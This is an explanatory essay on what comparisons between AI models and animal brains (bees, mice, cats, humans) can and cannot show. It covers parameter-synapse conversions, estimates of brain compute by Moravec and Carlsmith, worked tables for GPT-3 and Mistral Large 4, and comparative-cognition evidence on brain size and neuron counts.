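# What comparisons with insect and mammal brains can tell us about future AI systems

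## What is claimed when an AI system is said to match an insect or a mammal?

A brain comparison is a claim that an AI system is equivalent to some animal's nervous system in size, computing power, ability or behaviour. A half-joking proposal to measure AI models in bees lists OpenAI's language model Davinci as a "175-bee model". In February 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that the best AI systems are less smart than a house cat. Language Log reprinted his remarks in *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024).

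The figure of 175 bees is a count of numbers stored in a file, while LeCun's comparison with a cat is a judgement about what a system can do. Yet both remarks seem to place a model on a single scale of animals, with insects low down, mammals higher and people at the top. The difference between the two comparisons is easier to see once we know what a brain and a language model each consist of.

### Synapses and parameters

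A nerve cell, or neuron, passes signals to other cells. Chemicals from neighbouring cells reach its branches, the dendrites, and either quiet the cell or prompt it to fire. When it fires, a burst of electricity runs down its long tail, the axon, and the far end releases chemicals towards the next cells. The junction between two cells is called a synapse. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Much of learning consists of changes in those connections. The psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that neural pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it.

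An artificial neuron is a small calculation loosely modelled on a biological neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a "weight" that sets how much that input counts, adds up the results and passes on an output. The perceptron of 1958, the first machine to learn by adjusting such weights, read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would fall on the left or the right. It then changed its weights according to whether it had guessed correctly. Today's networks stack artificial neurons in dozens or hundreds of layers. The whole network is arithmetic done on computer chips, with no physical wires between the neurons.

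A parameter is a number in such a network that is set by training. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines parameters as all the "learnable variables or weights" in a model. Some are weights, and others are biases, which shift the threshold at which a neuron responds, or embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers (daily.dev, *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?*). The largest model in the GPT-3 family, which includes Davinci, has 175 billion parameters, and the joke proposal gets its 175 bees by assuming a billion synapses per bee.

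People compare synapses to parameters because each sets how strongly one unit affects another, but the two have little else in common. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". A maggot has a neuron that serves only to signal that the body has stretched too far, yet it has 130 inputs and 200 outputs and fires faster the further the body stretches. A modern network needs five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Brains also release slow-acting chemicals that adjust whole regions over seconds or minutes, and these have no clear counterpart in a standard artificial network.

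The linguist Mark Liberman raised the same difficulty about LeCun's comparison with a cat. He wrote on Language Log that a synapse, together with the branching cells it joins, is much more complicated than one parameter. He added that nobody is sure how much the extra complexity matters, though he suspects it does.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters start at random values, so its first predictions are worthless. The developer then feeds it a huge amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Stanford HAI's *What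 are Weights?* describes the finished model as "a specific configuration of billions of these weight values". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of training text only as more than 10 trillion tokens.

After this stage, a model continues any text in the style of what it has read. To make it a good assistant, developers train it further, in what they call post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a user's request, and receives a score based on a program or a person's stated preferences. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic describes the goal of post-training for Claude Opus 4.7 as an effective assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*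 (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after the initial training, though more computing power in the initial training also continues to help.

After training, a model's parameters stop changing. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a model that "boots up from fixed weights" and then only processes its tokens. Anything a user types affects the answer for as long as it remains part of the input, but it doesn't change the parameters. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy listed this among the reasons AI agents could not yet replace human workers: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." A developer can train the model further and release a new version, whereas a bee's synapses keep changing while the bee is using them.

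This way of making models involves two quantities of computing that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The computing power needed to run the model is a rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s). A brain's computing power is normally expressed as a rate too, so the natural comparison is with the running model. Training compute has no equally obvious equivalent in the animal, since one could compare it with a lifetime of learning or with the whole of evolution.

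### Four claims in one phrase

"This model is at the level of a mouse" can mean any of the following:

1. Equal size: the model has about as many parameters as the mouse has synapses.
2. Equal computing power: running the model takes about as many operations per second as the mouse's nervous system performs, on some estimate of what a nervous system does.
3. Equal ability: the model can do what a mouse can do, on some stated set of tasks.
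4. Similar behaviour: the model tends to act as a mouse acts, for instance by running from danger.

None of these follows from the one above it.

The animal an AI system is said to match can depend on whether the comparison uses size or computing power. A parameter count measures how many numbers a model contains, not how often the machine uses them. The same model performs more operations per second on faster chips, and a developer can let it work longer on a single question, a technique the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among those behind recent gains. Estimating an animal's computing power requires assumptions about how often a synapse passes a signal and how many operations each signal is worth. By parameters, Davinci equals 175 bees, which the bee proposal puts level with a hedgehog. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises a report by the researcher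 Ajeya Cotra that compares models with brains by the computing power they use, and in that comparison GPT-3 falls a bit short of a mouse.

Computing power alone doesn't determine ability. A network with random parameters is as large as the same network after training and takes as much computation to run, but its output is gibberish. The trained model's abilities come from training, which changes neither the parameter count nor the FLOP/s. Even among trained models, size is only a rough guide to ability, since a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one, as daily.dev notes.

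A claim about the size of a simulated brain can be mistaken for a claim about its abilities, as happened in 2009. A team led by Dharmendra Modha at IBM, working with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, simulated a network of 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), the laboratory's announcement, said that the simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, the outer layer of its brain. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) reported that Henry Markram, who was leading a rival project to simulate a rat's brain, wrote a furious denunciation saying that the simulation did not reach even the level of an ant's brain.

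So in the same month, one machine was rated both above a cat and below an ant. Modha's own claim was more modest than the headlines. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he kept telling journalists that it was only "a cat-SCALE simulation", not a cat brain. His team's prize was for high-performance computing, and the work deserved it on those terms. But nobody at the time had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water, and simulating a billion neurons did not by itself bring a working cat simulation any closer.

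A system's ability and behaviour can also differ. Ability is what a system can do if something calls for it, and behaviour is what it actually does. A well-fed cat, for example, can catch mice but may not do so. In June 2026, Anthropic described two configurations of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same parameters. Fable 5, the version for general release, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The two score about the same on tests where those safeguards stay inactive. Where the safeguards trigger, Fable 5 scores like a different Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who knew only the parameter count could not tell the two configurations apart or predict which requests each would carry out.

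### Who makes these comparisons, and what they leave out

The bee proposal is meant to make large numbers easier to grasp. Few people have a feel for a number like 175 billion, but a bee is familiar. Taken literally, the comparison claims only equal size, and even that depends on counting one parameter as one synapse, which the proposal's footnotes describe as only roughly right. But readers tend to hear "one bee" as a level of cleverness rather than a quantity of storage, and the proposal contains no evidence about cleverness.

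LeCun uses the comparison with a cat to play down the abilities of current AI systems. In February 2024 he estimated that the largest language models had about as many parameters as a cat has synapses, so "maybe we are at the size of a cat". He then asked why such systems could not remember, plan and understand the physical world as a cat does, and concluded that the field was "missing something conceptually big". This argument is more careful than the slogan suggests, because LeCun denies that size is enough for ability. But it relies on an unstated assumption that a parameter is worth about as much as a synapse. If a synapse were instead worth a hundred parameters, the models of 2024 would have been far smaller than a cat's brain, and their size could explain the failure without any missing concept.

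"Less smart than a cat" is a claim about a particular list of abilities. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the ones LeCun credits to cats: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning. Liberman replied that smartness covers many things and that cats cannot summarise the news. LeCun does not dispute that cats lack this ability. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026, by then running his own company, AMI, he was still using the house cat comparison, and that he granted in the same talk that language models pass exams and write emails. A list made up of tasks like these would reverse the ranking, and there may be no single scale for deciding which is smarter overall.

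LeCun has also drawn a conclusion about danger from such a comparison. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI spoke of the urgent need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun answered that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He was judging what AI systems might do by how their abilities rank against a cat's, and that judgement needs separate evidence.

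Karnofsky wants to forecast and, to some extent, to warn. Cotra's report estimates how much compute a capable AI system needs by using biological anchors, which are quantities from biology such as the brain's estimated FLOP/s. It then estimates when somebody could afford to train a model about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks that people do. Karnofsky presents the answer as a reason to start thinking now about how developing such AI could go well or badly. This kind of forecast has to infer ability from computing power, because otherwise it would predict only when a large computer will exist.

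To his credit, he is open about the step from these estimates to a claim about ability. He writes that large models before 2020 were in the range of a honeybee's brain on these estimates, so one should ask whether the AI systems of that time seemed "as smart as insects". He then cites an attempt to check this by Guille Costa, an intern at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Costa concluded that the most impressive honeybee abilities he could pinpoint appeared to be within reach of AI systems. Costa's check is the right kind of evidence for that step, although it covers only the abilities he thought of.

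Another objection would apply even if all the measurements supported a comparison. Animals have bodies, can die and mostly live among others of their kind, while a language model has no body to keep alive and no companions. Karpathy holds that such differences in what shaped the two kinds of mind matter more than differences in hardware or learning method, and that people who picture a language model as an animal will misjudge it.

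## How is a nervous system converted into parameters or computing power?

To compare a model with an animal by size or computing power, we need a way to convert nerve tissue into parameters or operations. A brain doesn't come with a list of its parameters or a count of its operations, so people estimate these by taking a part of the nervous system that they can count or imitate and multiplying up to the whole.

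### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists know fairly well what the retina does, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
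2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS.

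Moravec's estimate for the human brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. At that rate, a housefly's brain, with about 100,000 neurons, needs 100 million instructions per second (100 MIPS). Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle of the time, had roughly that much computing power, so Moravec credited it with the mental power of a housefly.

The first three steps rest on programs that did the job, and they don't require anyone to know how a neuron works. The fourth is much less reliable. Moravec's 100,000 is a ratio of volumes, but he also gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. By neuron count, the brain equals only 1,000 retinas, which lowers the human estimate to 1 million MIPS and the fly estimate from 100 MIPS to 1. His fly estimate is higher because he scales by volume from the retina to a person, then by neuron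 count from a person to a fly.

Moravec checks his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the human brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he has no separate evidence for that fraction, and someone with a different estimate for the brain could have found a different fraction plausible.

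Moravec also concedes that 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate the combined function of about a thousand neurons. This approach may suit a human brain, with its large regular structures, better than a fly's, whose neurons he describes as hardwired, each with its own connections and function.

### Counting the signals between neurons

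Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and may be harder to imitate than Moravec thought. Moravec's figures work out to 1,000 instructions per second for each cell that sends signals out of the retina, whereas recent neural networks that predict the firing of such cells use at least 10 million FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith also treats those networks as weak evidence, since a simpler program might predict the firing equally well.

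His preferred method is to estimate what it would cost to model the signals that pass between neurons. Each time a neuron fires, it sends a "spike" to the synapses at the end of its axon. The cost of a brain is then:

FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first part covers the effect of spikes on the cells that receive them. The second covers each neuron's "decision" whether to fire. For a human brain, Carlsmith uses these values:

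| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Cost of synapses, in FLOP/s** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **Cost of neurons, in FLOP/s** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith's firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which used 100 spikes per second. He chose it mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites one calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

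One FLOP per spike would be enough if all that matters is that the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which takes one addition. The high value of 100 allows for complications, such as the effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds. The computing power per neuron ranges from that of a simple artificial neuron updated 100 times per second to that of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents in a nerve cell, updated 10,000 times per second. Carlsmith adds a similar amount for learning and nothing for other kinds of signal. After rounding, the total stays between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

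Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might use far fewer.

Counting parts can badly overestimate a machine's computing power, as Carlsmith shows with a computer chip. The V100, a chip often used for AI, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we count every synapse. Recordings from small networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables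 capture most of their activity. If so, a model might need less computing power if it treated whole groups of cells as one unit.

Other choices raise the estimate. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, this takes at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. There is also no complete simulation of a simpler animal that could settle the question. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

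The same formula works for other animals if we assume their neurons resemble ours. An Open Philanthropy intern posting as guicost, whose check on honeybees Karnofsky cites, applied it to a bee with a million neurons and a billion synapses. With values from the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, the synapses need 3 billion FLOP/s and the neurons 10 billion. In a human brain, the same values give roughly equal amounts for the two. By these counts a bee has fewer synapses per neuron than a human, so its total depends mostly on how complicated we think a neuron is. The assumption that bee neurons need as much computation as human ones therefore matters a great deal, and guicost, who has no background in neuroscience, was very unsure of it.

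### One synapse for one parameter

The simplest conversion ignores speed and treats each synapse as one parameter. The bee proposal does this, and its billion synapses per bee match guicost's figure exactly. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks:

- The figure that guicost uses covers the whole brain: a million neurons and a billion synapses, or 1,000 synapses per neuron.
- The bee proposal counts only the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain involved in learning and memory, which it treats as a forebrain. It takes about 140,000 neurons and gives each of them 7,000 synapses, a figure borrowed from the human brain. The product is 980 million.

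So the two counts cover different parts of the bee. If we exchange their assumptions about synapses per neuron, the whole brain gets 7 billion synapses and the mushroom bodies get 140 million, a fiftyfold difference. The original totals agree because the bee proposal uses about a seventh as many neurons and seven times as many synapses per neuron.

LeCun used the same conversion for a cat. In remarks reprinted by Language Log, he multiplied 800 million neurons by 2,000 synapses each to get 1.6 trillion synapses. The article containing his remarks also included a rumoured size for GPT-4 of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. That totals 1.76 trillion parameters, slightly more than the cat's synapse count. But if we assume 7,000 synapses per neuron, as the bee proposal would, the cat has 5.6 trillion synapses, and the rumoured GPT-4 has about a third as many parameters.

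### Two models on the animal scale

We can apply these methods to two real models, GPT-3 and Mistral Large 4. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 model from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion for any one token, because it contains many sub-networks and sends each token through just a few. For models of this kind, we can count either all the parameters or only those active at one time.

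We convert parameters into neurons by dividing by the number of synapses per neuron. To calculate computing power, we assume that each active parameter uses about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. At ten tokens per second, GPT-3 performs 3.5 trillion FLOP/s and Mistral Large 4 performs 0.98 trillion. guicost's middle values for the brain come to about 3 FLOP/s per synapse and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, so a neuron and its synapses together use 16,000 FLOP/s if it has 2,000 synapses and 31,000 if it has 7,000. Moravec's rate is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and the table treats an instruction as one FLOP.

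The animals are a bee with 1 million neurons, a mouse with about 100 million and a cat with 800 million.

| Conversion | GPT-3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, 2,000 synapses per neuron | 88 million neurons: nearly a mouse | 525 million neurons: two thirds of a cat |
| All parameters, 7,000 synapses per neuron | 25 million: a quarter of a mouse | 150 million: a mouse and a half |
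| Active parameters, 2,000 synapses per neuron | 88 million: nearly a mouse | 25 million: a quarter of a mouse |
| Active parameters, 7,000 synapses per neuron | 25 million: a quarter of a mouse | 7 million: seven bees |
| Carlsmith's method, 2,000 synapses per neuron | 220 million: two mice | 61 million: over half a mouse |
| Carlsmith's method, 7,000 synapses per neuron | 110 million: a mouse | 32 million: a third of a mouse |
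| Moravec's method | 3.5 billion: more than four cats | 980 million: slightly more than a cat |

Depending on the conversion, Mistral Large 4 is equivalent to anything from seven bees to a cat, and GPT-3 to anything from a quarter of a mouse to four cats. Mistral Large 4 has six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third of the computing power, because it uses only a minority of its parameters for each token. Whether newer models match larger animals than older models did therefore depends on the measure.

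The last three rows also depend on how fast the model runs. At 100 tokens per second, every figure in them is ten times higher, though the model's parameters and answers stay the same. GPT-3 then uses as much computing power as nearly three cat brains by Carlsmith's method with 2,000 synapses per neuron, and about a third of a human brain by Moravec's.

Using only the middle values leaves out most of Carlsmith's uncertainty. If we take his lowest values throughout, with 2,000 synapses per neuron, GPT-3 at ten tokens per second matches about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the number in a human brain. With his highest values, it matches 3 million neurons, the number in three bees. The values are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme, but his estimates don't rule out a large part of that range.

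Even the number of parameters counted as one bee varies. The table equates 49 billion active parameters with seven bees because it uses 7,000 synapses for every neuron. The bee proposal counts one billion parameters per bee, so the same number equals 49 bees.

### What is a synapse worth?

We could try to make the exchange rate more reliable by estimating how much information a synapse stores. Moravec assumes one byte, or eight bits. Carlsmith collects estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, including one study's estimate of at least 4.7 bits. Other researchers argue that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths, which can store only one bit.

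A model's parameters don't have a fixed information content either. Stored at 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits, which would fill about 600 billion synapses at 4.7 bits per synapse. But developers can often compress parameters to eight or even four bits with little loss of performance. At four bits, GPT-3 would fill only about 150 billion synapses. One synapse per parameter is therefore a tolerable guess if only storage matters.

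The computing a synapse needs may matter as well as its storage. Some theorists model a synapse as several linked variables, some quick to change and others slow, so that new learning doesn't wipe out old memories. On Carlsmith's very uncertain figures, such a synapse could take 2 to 30 times as much computing as one with a single parameter.

The neuron may be the source of a much larger error. Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2021 that it takes a network of five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron (Carlsmith discusses their 2020 preprint). They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers did this very accurately.

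Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the cell's existing voltage. When the researchers removed the NMDA effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one cell. For 100 billion neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times his best guess for the whole brain. Based on the layer sizes he lists, the network also has about 9 million weights, while the cell it imitates has 1,278 inputs. At 9 million parameters per neuron, GPT-3 would be equivalent to about 19,000 neurons, a fifth of a housefly's total, and Mistral Large 4 would roughly match the fly.

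There are good reasons not to take that figure literally. The researchers were imitating a simulated cell, and they thought a smaller network could probably do it. They also required very precise predictions, although a brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do what a supercomputer does.

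Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that branching dendrites might add little computation because signals from the synapses merge along the branches on their way to the cell body. This means there can't be more places where signals combine than there are inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that only adds up 1,000 inputs uses 1,010 FLOP each time. Grouping the inputs on ten branches, each with its own calculation, raises that to 1,120. Even a separate calculation for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

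But this argument assumes that the model already does computation for every input at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives, and there the extra calculations could multiply the compute required by 100 or more. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to model a neuron's firing. The argument therefore makes the seven-layer result seem less alarming but doesn't refute that result.

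### Which parts of the brain, and how much training?

Most of an animal's brain does things that a language model doesn't have to do. Readers of Language Log raised this objection to LeCun's comparison with a cat, whose neurons also handle movement, sight and hearing. Liberman replied that LeCun was talking about artificial neural networks in general, which people also use for images, sound and robot control. That is a fair reading of LeCun, but his figures still compare the parameters of a language model with the synapses of a whole cat. If we counted only the synapses that do comparable work, the model would have the larger number, though for language it is hard to say which synapses those would be.

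The human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, poses a similar problem. It contains about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, but makes up only about a tenth of its mass. Some people are born without a cerebellum, and in a few reported cases their intelligence is only mildly affected or not affected at all. Carlsmith still includes the cerebellum because he wants enough computing power for everything a brain can do, which may include calligraphy and surgery.

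Including the cerebellum also distorts any count that multiplies neurons by an average number of synapses, because most of its neurons are tiny cells with few synapses each. Assigning 7,000 synapses to each of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain gives about 600 trillion, six times the usual figure of 100 trillion. A whole-brain average of about 1,200 would fit the usual figure better. The difference between the table's rows for 2,000 and 7,000 synapses per neuron is therefore partly a disagreement about which neurons to count.

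All these conversions also leave out training. Young children have more synapses than adults but know far less. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how long they trained, yet these conversions would match both to the same animal.

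We could include an animal's learning by multiplying its computing power by its lifetime. A human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for the billion seconds in about 31 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. But this leaves out the evolution that set up the brain to learn. It also treats an animal's learning like a model's training, which only has to happen once. Every new bee has to learn the local flowers, whereas a developer can train a model once and run thousands of copies. Moravec made the same point about robots, since what one robot learns can be copied to another, while animals learn individually.

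### Does an error of a few orders of magnitude matter?

Defenders of these conversions can reply that an error of a factor of 100 or 1,000 matters little on a scale that spans much larger differences. A person has nearly a million times as many neurons as a housefly, so an error of a factor of 100 could not make us confuse the two. guicost makes a similar argument. It estimates that bees need about a thousand times as much computing as a comparable image classifier, but argues that this result still broadly supports using brains as a guide, because the uncertainty in the estimates is of a similar size.

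I think this reply works for some purposes. Someone who wants to know roughly when computers will have enough power for a task can tolerate a large error, because computing power has grown exponentially. At one doubling every 18 months, the pace Moravec gives for the 1980s, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by about ten years, which is serious, but the forecast is still useful.

The conversions are too imprecise to support statements about particular animals. A mouse has about 100 times as many neurons as a bee, and a cat has eight times as many as a mouse. An error of a factor of 100 is enough to reverse the order of either pair, as the table shows. None of the conversions can therefore establish that a model has reached the size of a cat's brain rather than a mouse's.

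The reply also assumes that the errors are no larger than two or three orders of magnitude. If every neuron needed a network as large as the one that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the estimate for a human brain would rise by about six orders. The estimates for other animals would rise by the same factor, so every AI model would be about a million times smaller relative to them than before. That is roughly the difference between the estimates for a person and a housefly.

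## Does the size of a nervous system predict what it can do?

Even a perfect conversion of an AI model into an equivalent number of neurons would be little help in predicting the model's abilities unless animals with more neurons can also do more. Among closely related animals, those with more neurons often do better on at least some tests. Size is a much poorer guide across distant groups, such as birds and apes, and insects can do a surprising amount with very small brains.

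### Why biologists reject the ladder

Aristotle ranked nature on a ladder of perfection, from lifeless objects at the bottom through plants, animals without backbones and animals with backbones to people at the top. Marino (2003), in *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?*, finds traces of this ladder in words scientists still use, such as "higher", "primitive" and "highly evolved". Someone who places an AI system above an insect and below a cat is using the same ladder.

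In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that ranking species on a ladder is incompatible with evolution. As Macphail (1987) explains in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, they reasoned that evolution produces a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. A goldfish is not an early version of a rat, because both have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor. Dewey (2007) argues that a rat that became a little smarter would not start to think like a cat, because cats did not descend from rats and each species thinks in its own way.

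Hodos and Campbell were criticising psychologists who wrote as though species formed a ladder from lower to higher. One of them, M. E. Bitterman, studied goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys with his colleagues. In one task, an animal learned which of two choices brought food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switched which one did. Rats adjusted faster as the switches continued, but Bitterman at first found no such improvement in goldfish. He classified each species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike", and wrote about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". But turtles behaved like rats when they had to choose by location and like fish when they had to choose by appearance. Bitterman later withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve.

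We can compare species' abilities without placing them on a ladder. Macphail accepts that if one species can solve a wider range of problems than another, we may reasonably call it more intelligent. Some psychologists go further and hold that separate lineages progress through similar grades of intelligence, which they call anagenesis. Greenberg defends a modified scale along these lines. Macphail worries that two species may have reached their abilities by quite different routes, in which case the less capable one isn't at an earlier stage of the same progression. This worry applies more strongly to AI systems, so if a model matches a bee on some task, we have no reason to expect a larger version to match a mouse next.

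Macphail went further. He thought experiments had failed to show any difference in intellect among vertebrates other than humans, and he proposed to assume there was none until someone showed otherwise. If he was right, brain size makes no difference to intelligence among these animals, from goldfish to chimpanzees. Later tests give some reason to doubt this.

More recently, Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, question the common assumption that species have different amounts of a single general intelligence. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), who discuss this argument in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, explain that an animal's ways of sensing and moving are part of how it thinks. On this view, a test that tries to exclude differences in sensing and moving also excludes part of the intelligence it is meant to measure.

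### Brain volume and self-control

The best evidence that size matters comes from a test of self-control in 36 species, which Evan MacLean and colleagues published in 2014. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes one of the tasks. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either open end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal can see the food through the side. The animal fails if it tries to grab the food through the wall instead of going round to the end.

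Brain volume was the best predictor of how well a species did. It explained considerably more of the variation than brain volume adjusted for body size, which many researchers had preferred because big animals tend to have big brains. But 23 of the 36 species were primates, and theGIST's *Impulsive Animals* (2014) notes that the Asian elephant seemed to be an exception, so the pattern may hold mainly among primates.

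Can Kabadayi and colleagues then gave the tube task to ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws, and combined the results with MacLean's data on seven other birds. Among these birds, absolute brain size again predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. But ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains have more than 25 times the volume, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large. Chappell concludes that size helps explain differences within a group of related animals but can't explain differences between groups.

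One task is a narrow basis for a claim about intelligence. Four of the bird species, none of them crows, improved significantly over the trials, so the score may partly depend on how much experience an animal has had with transparent objects. The ravens' result is probably not specific to the tube task, though, because a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, reports a similar match on a wider range of skills.

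This pattern suggests that size has a limited use in comparing AI systems. If two models have similar designs and training, the larger one may well be more capable, as with two crows. But a language model differs from a cat far more than a raven differs from a chimpanzee, since ravens and chimpanzees share an ancestor and both think with neurons.

### Would counting neurons work better?

Volume may be a poor measure because neurons differ in size and in how tightly they are packed. The brain of a sea hare, a giant sea slug, is much larger than an entire fruit fly but has less than a fifth as many neurons. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) describes a method that made counting much easier. Researchers blend the brain into a soup to free the nuclei from the cells, then count the nuclei.

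In the table below, the figures for the smallest brains come from Stolte, those for the honeybee and the whale from Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, those for birds from *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016), and those for humans and elephants from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
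| Fairy wasp | fewer than 10,000 |
| Sea hare | 18,000 |
| Desert harvester ant | about 90,000 |
| Fruit fly | about 100,000 |
| Honeybee | fewer than 1 million |
| Songbirds | 136 million to 2.17 billion |
| Parrots | 227 million to 3.14 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| Whale | more than 200 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion |

Neuron counts do make the birds less puzzling. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Birds also keep a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain, the part most closely associated with intelligent behaviour. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study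 gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016). More directly, *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, were more inventive.

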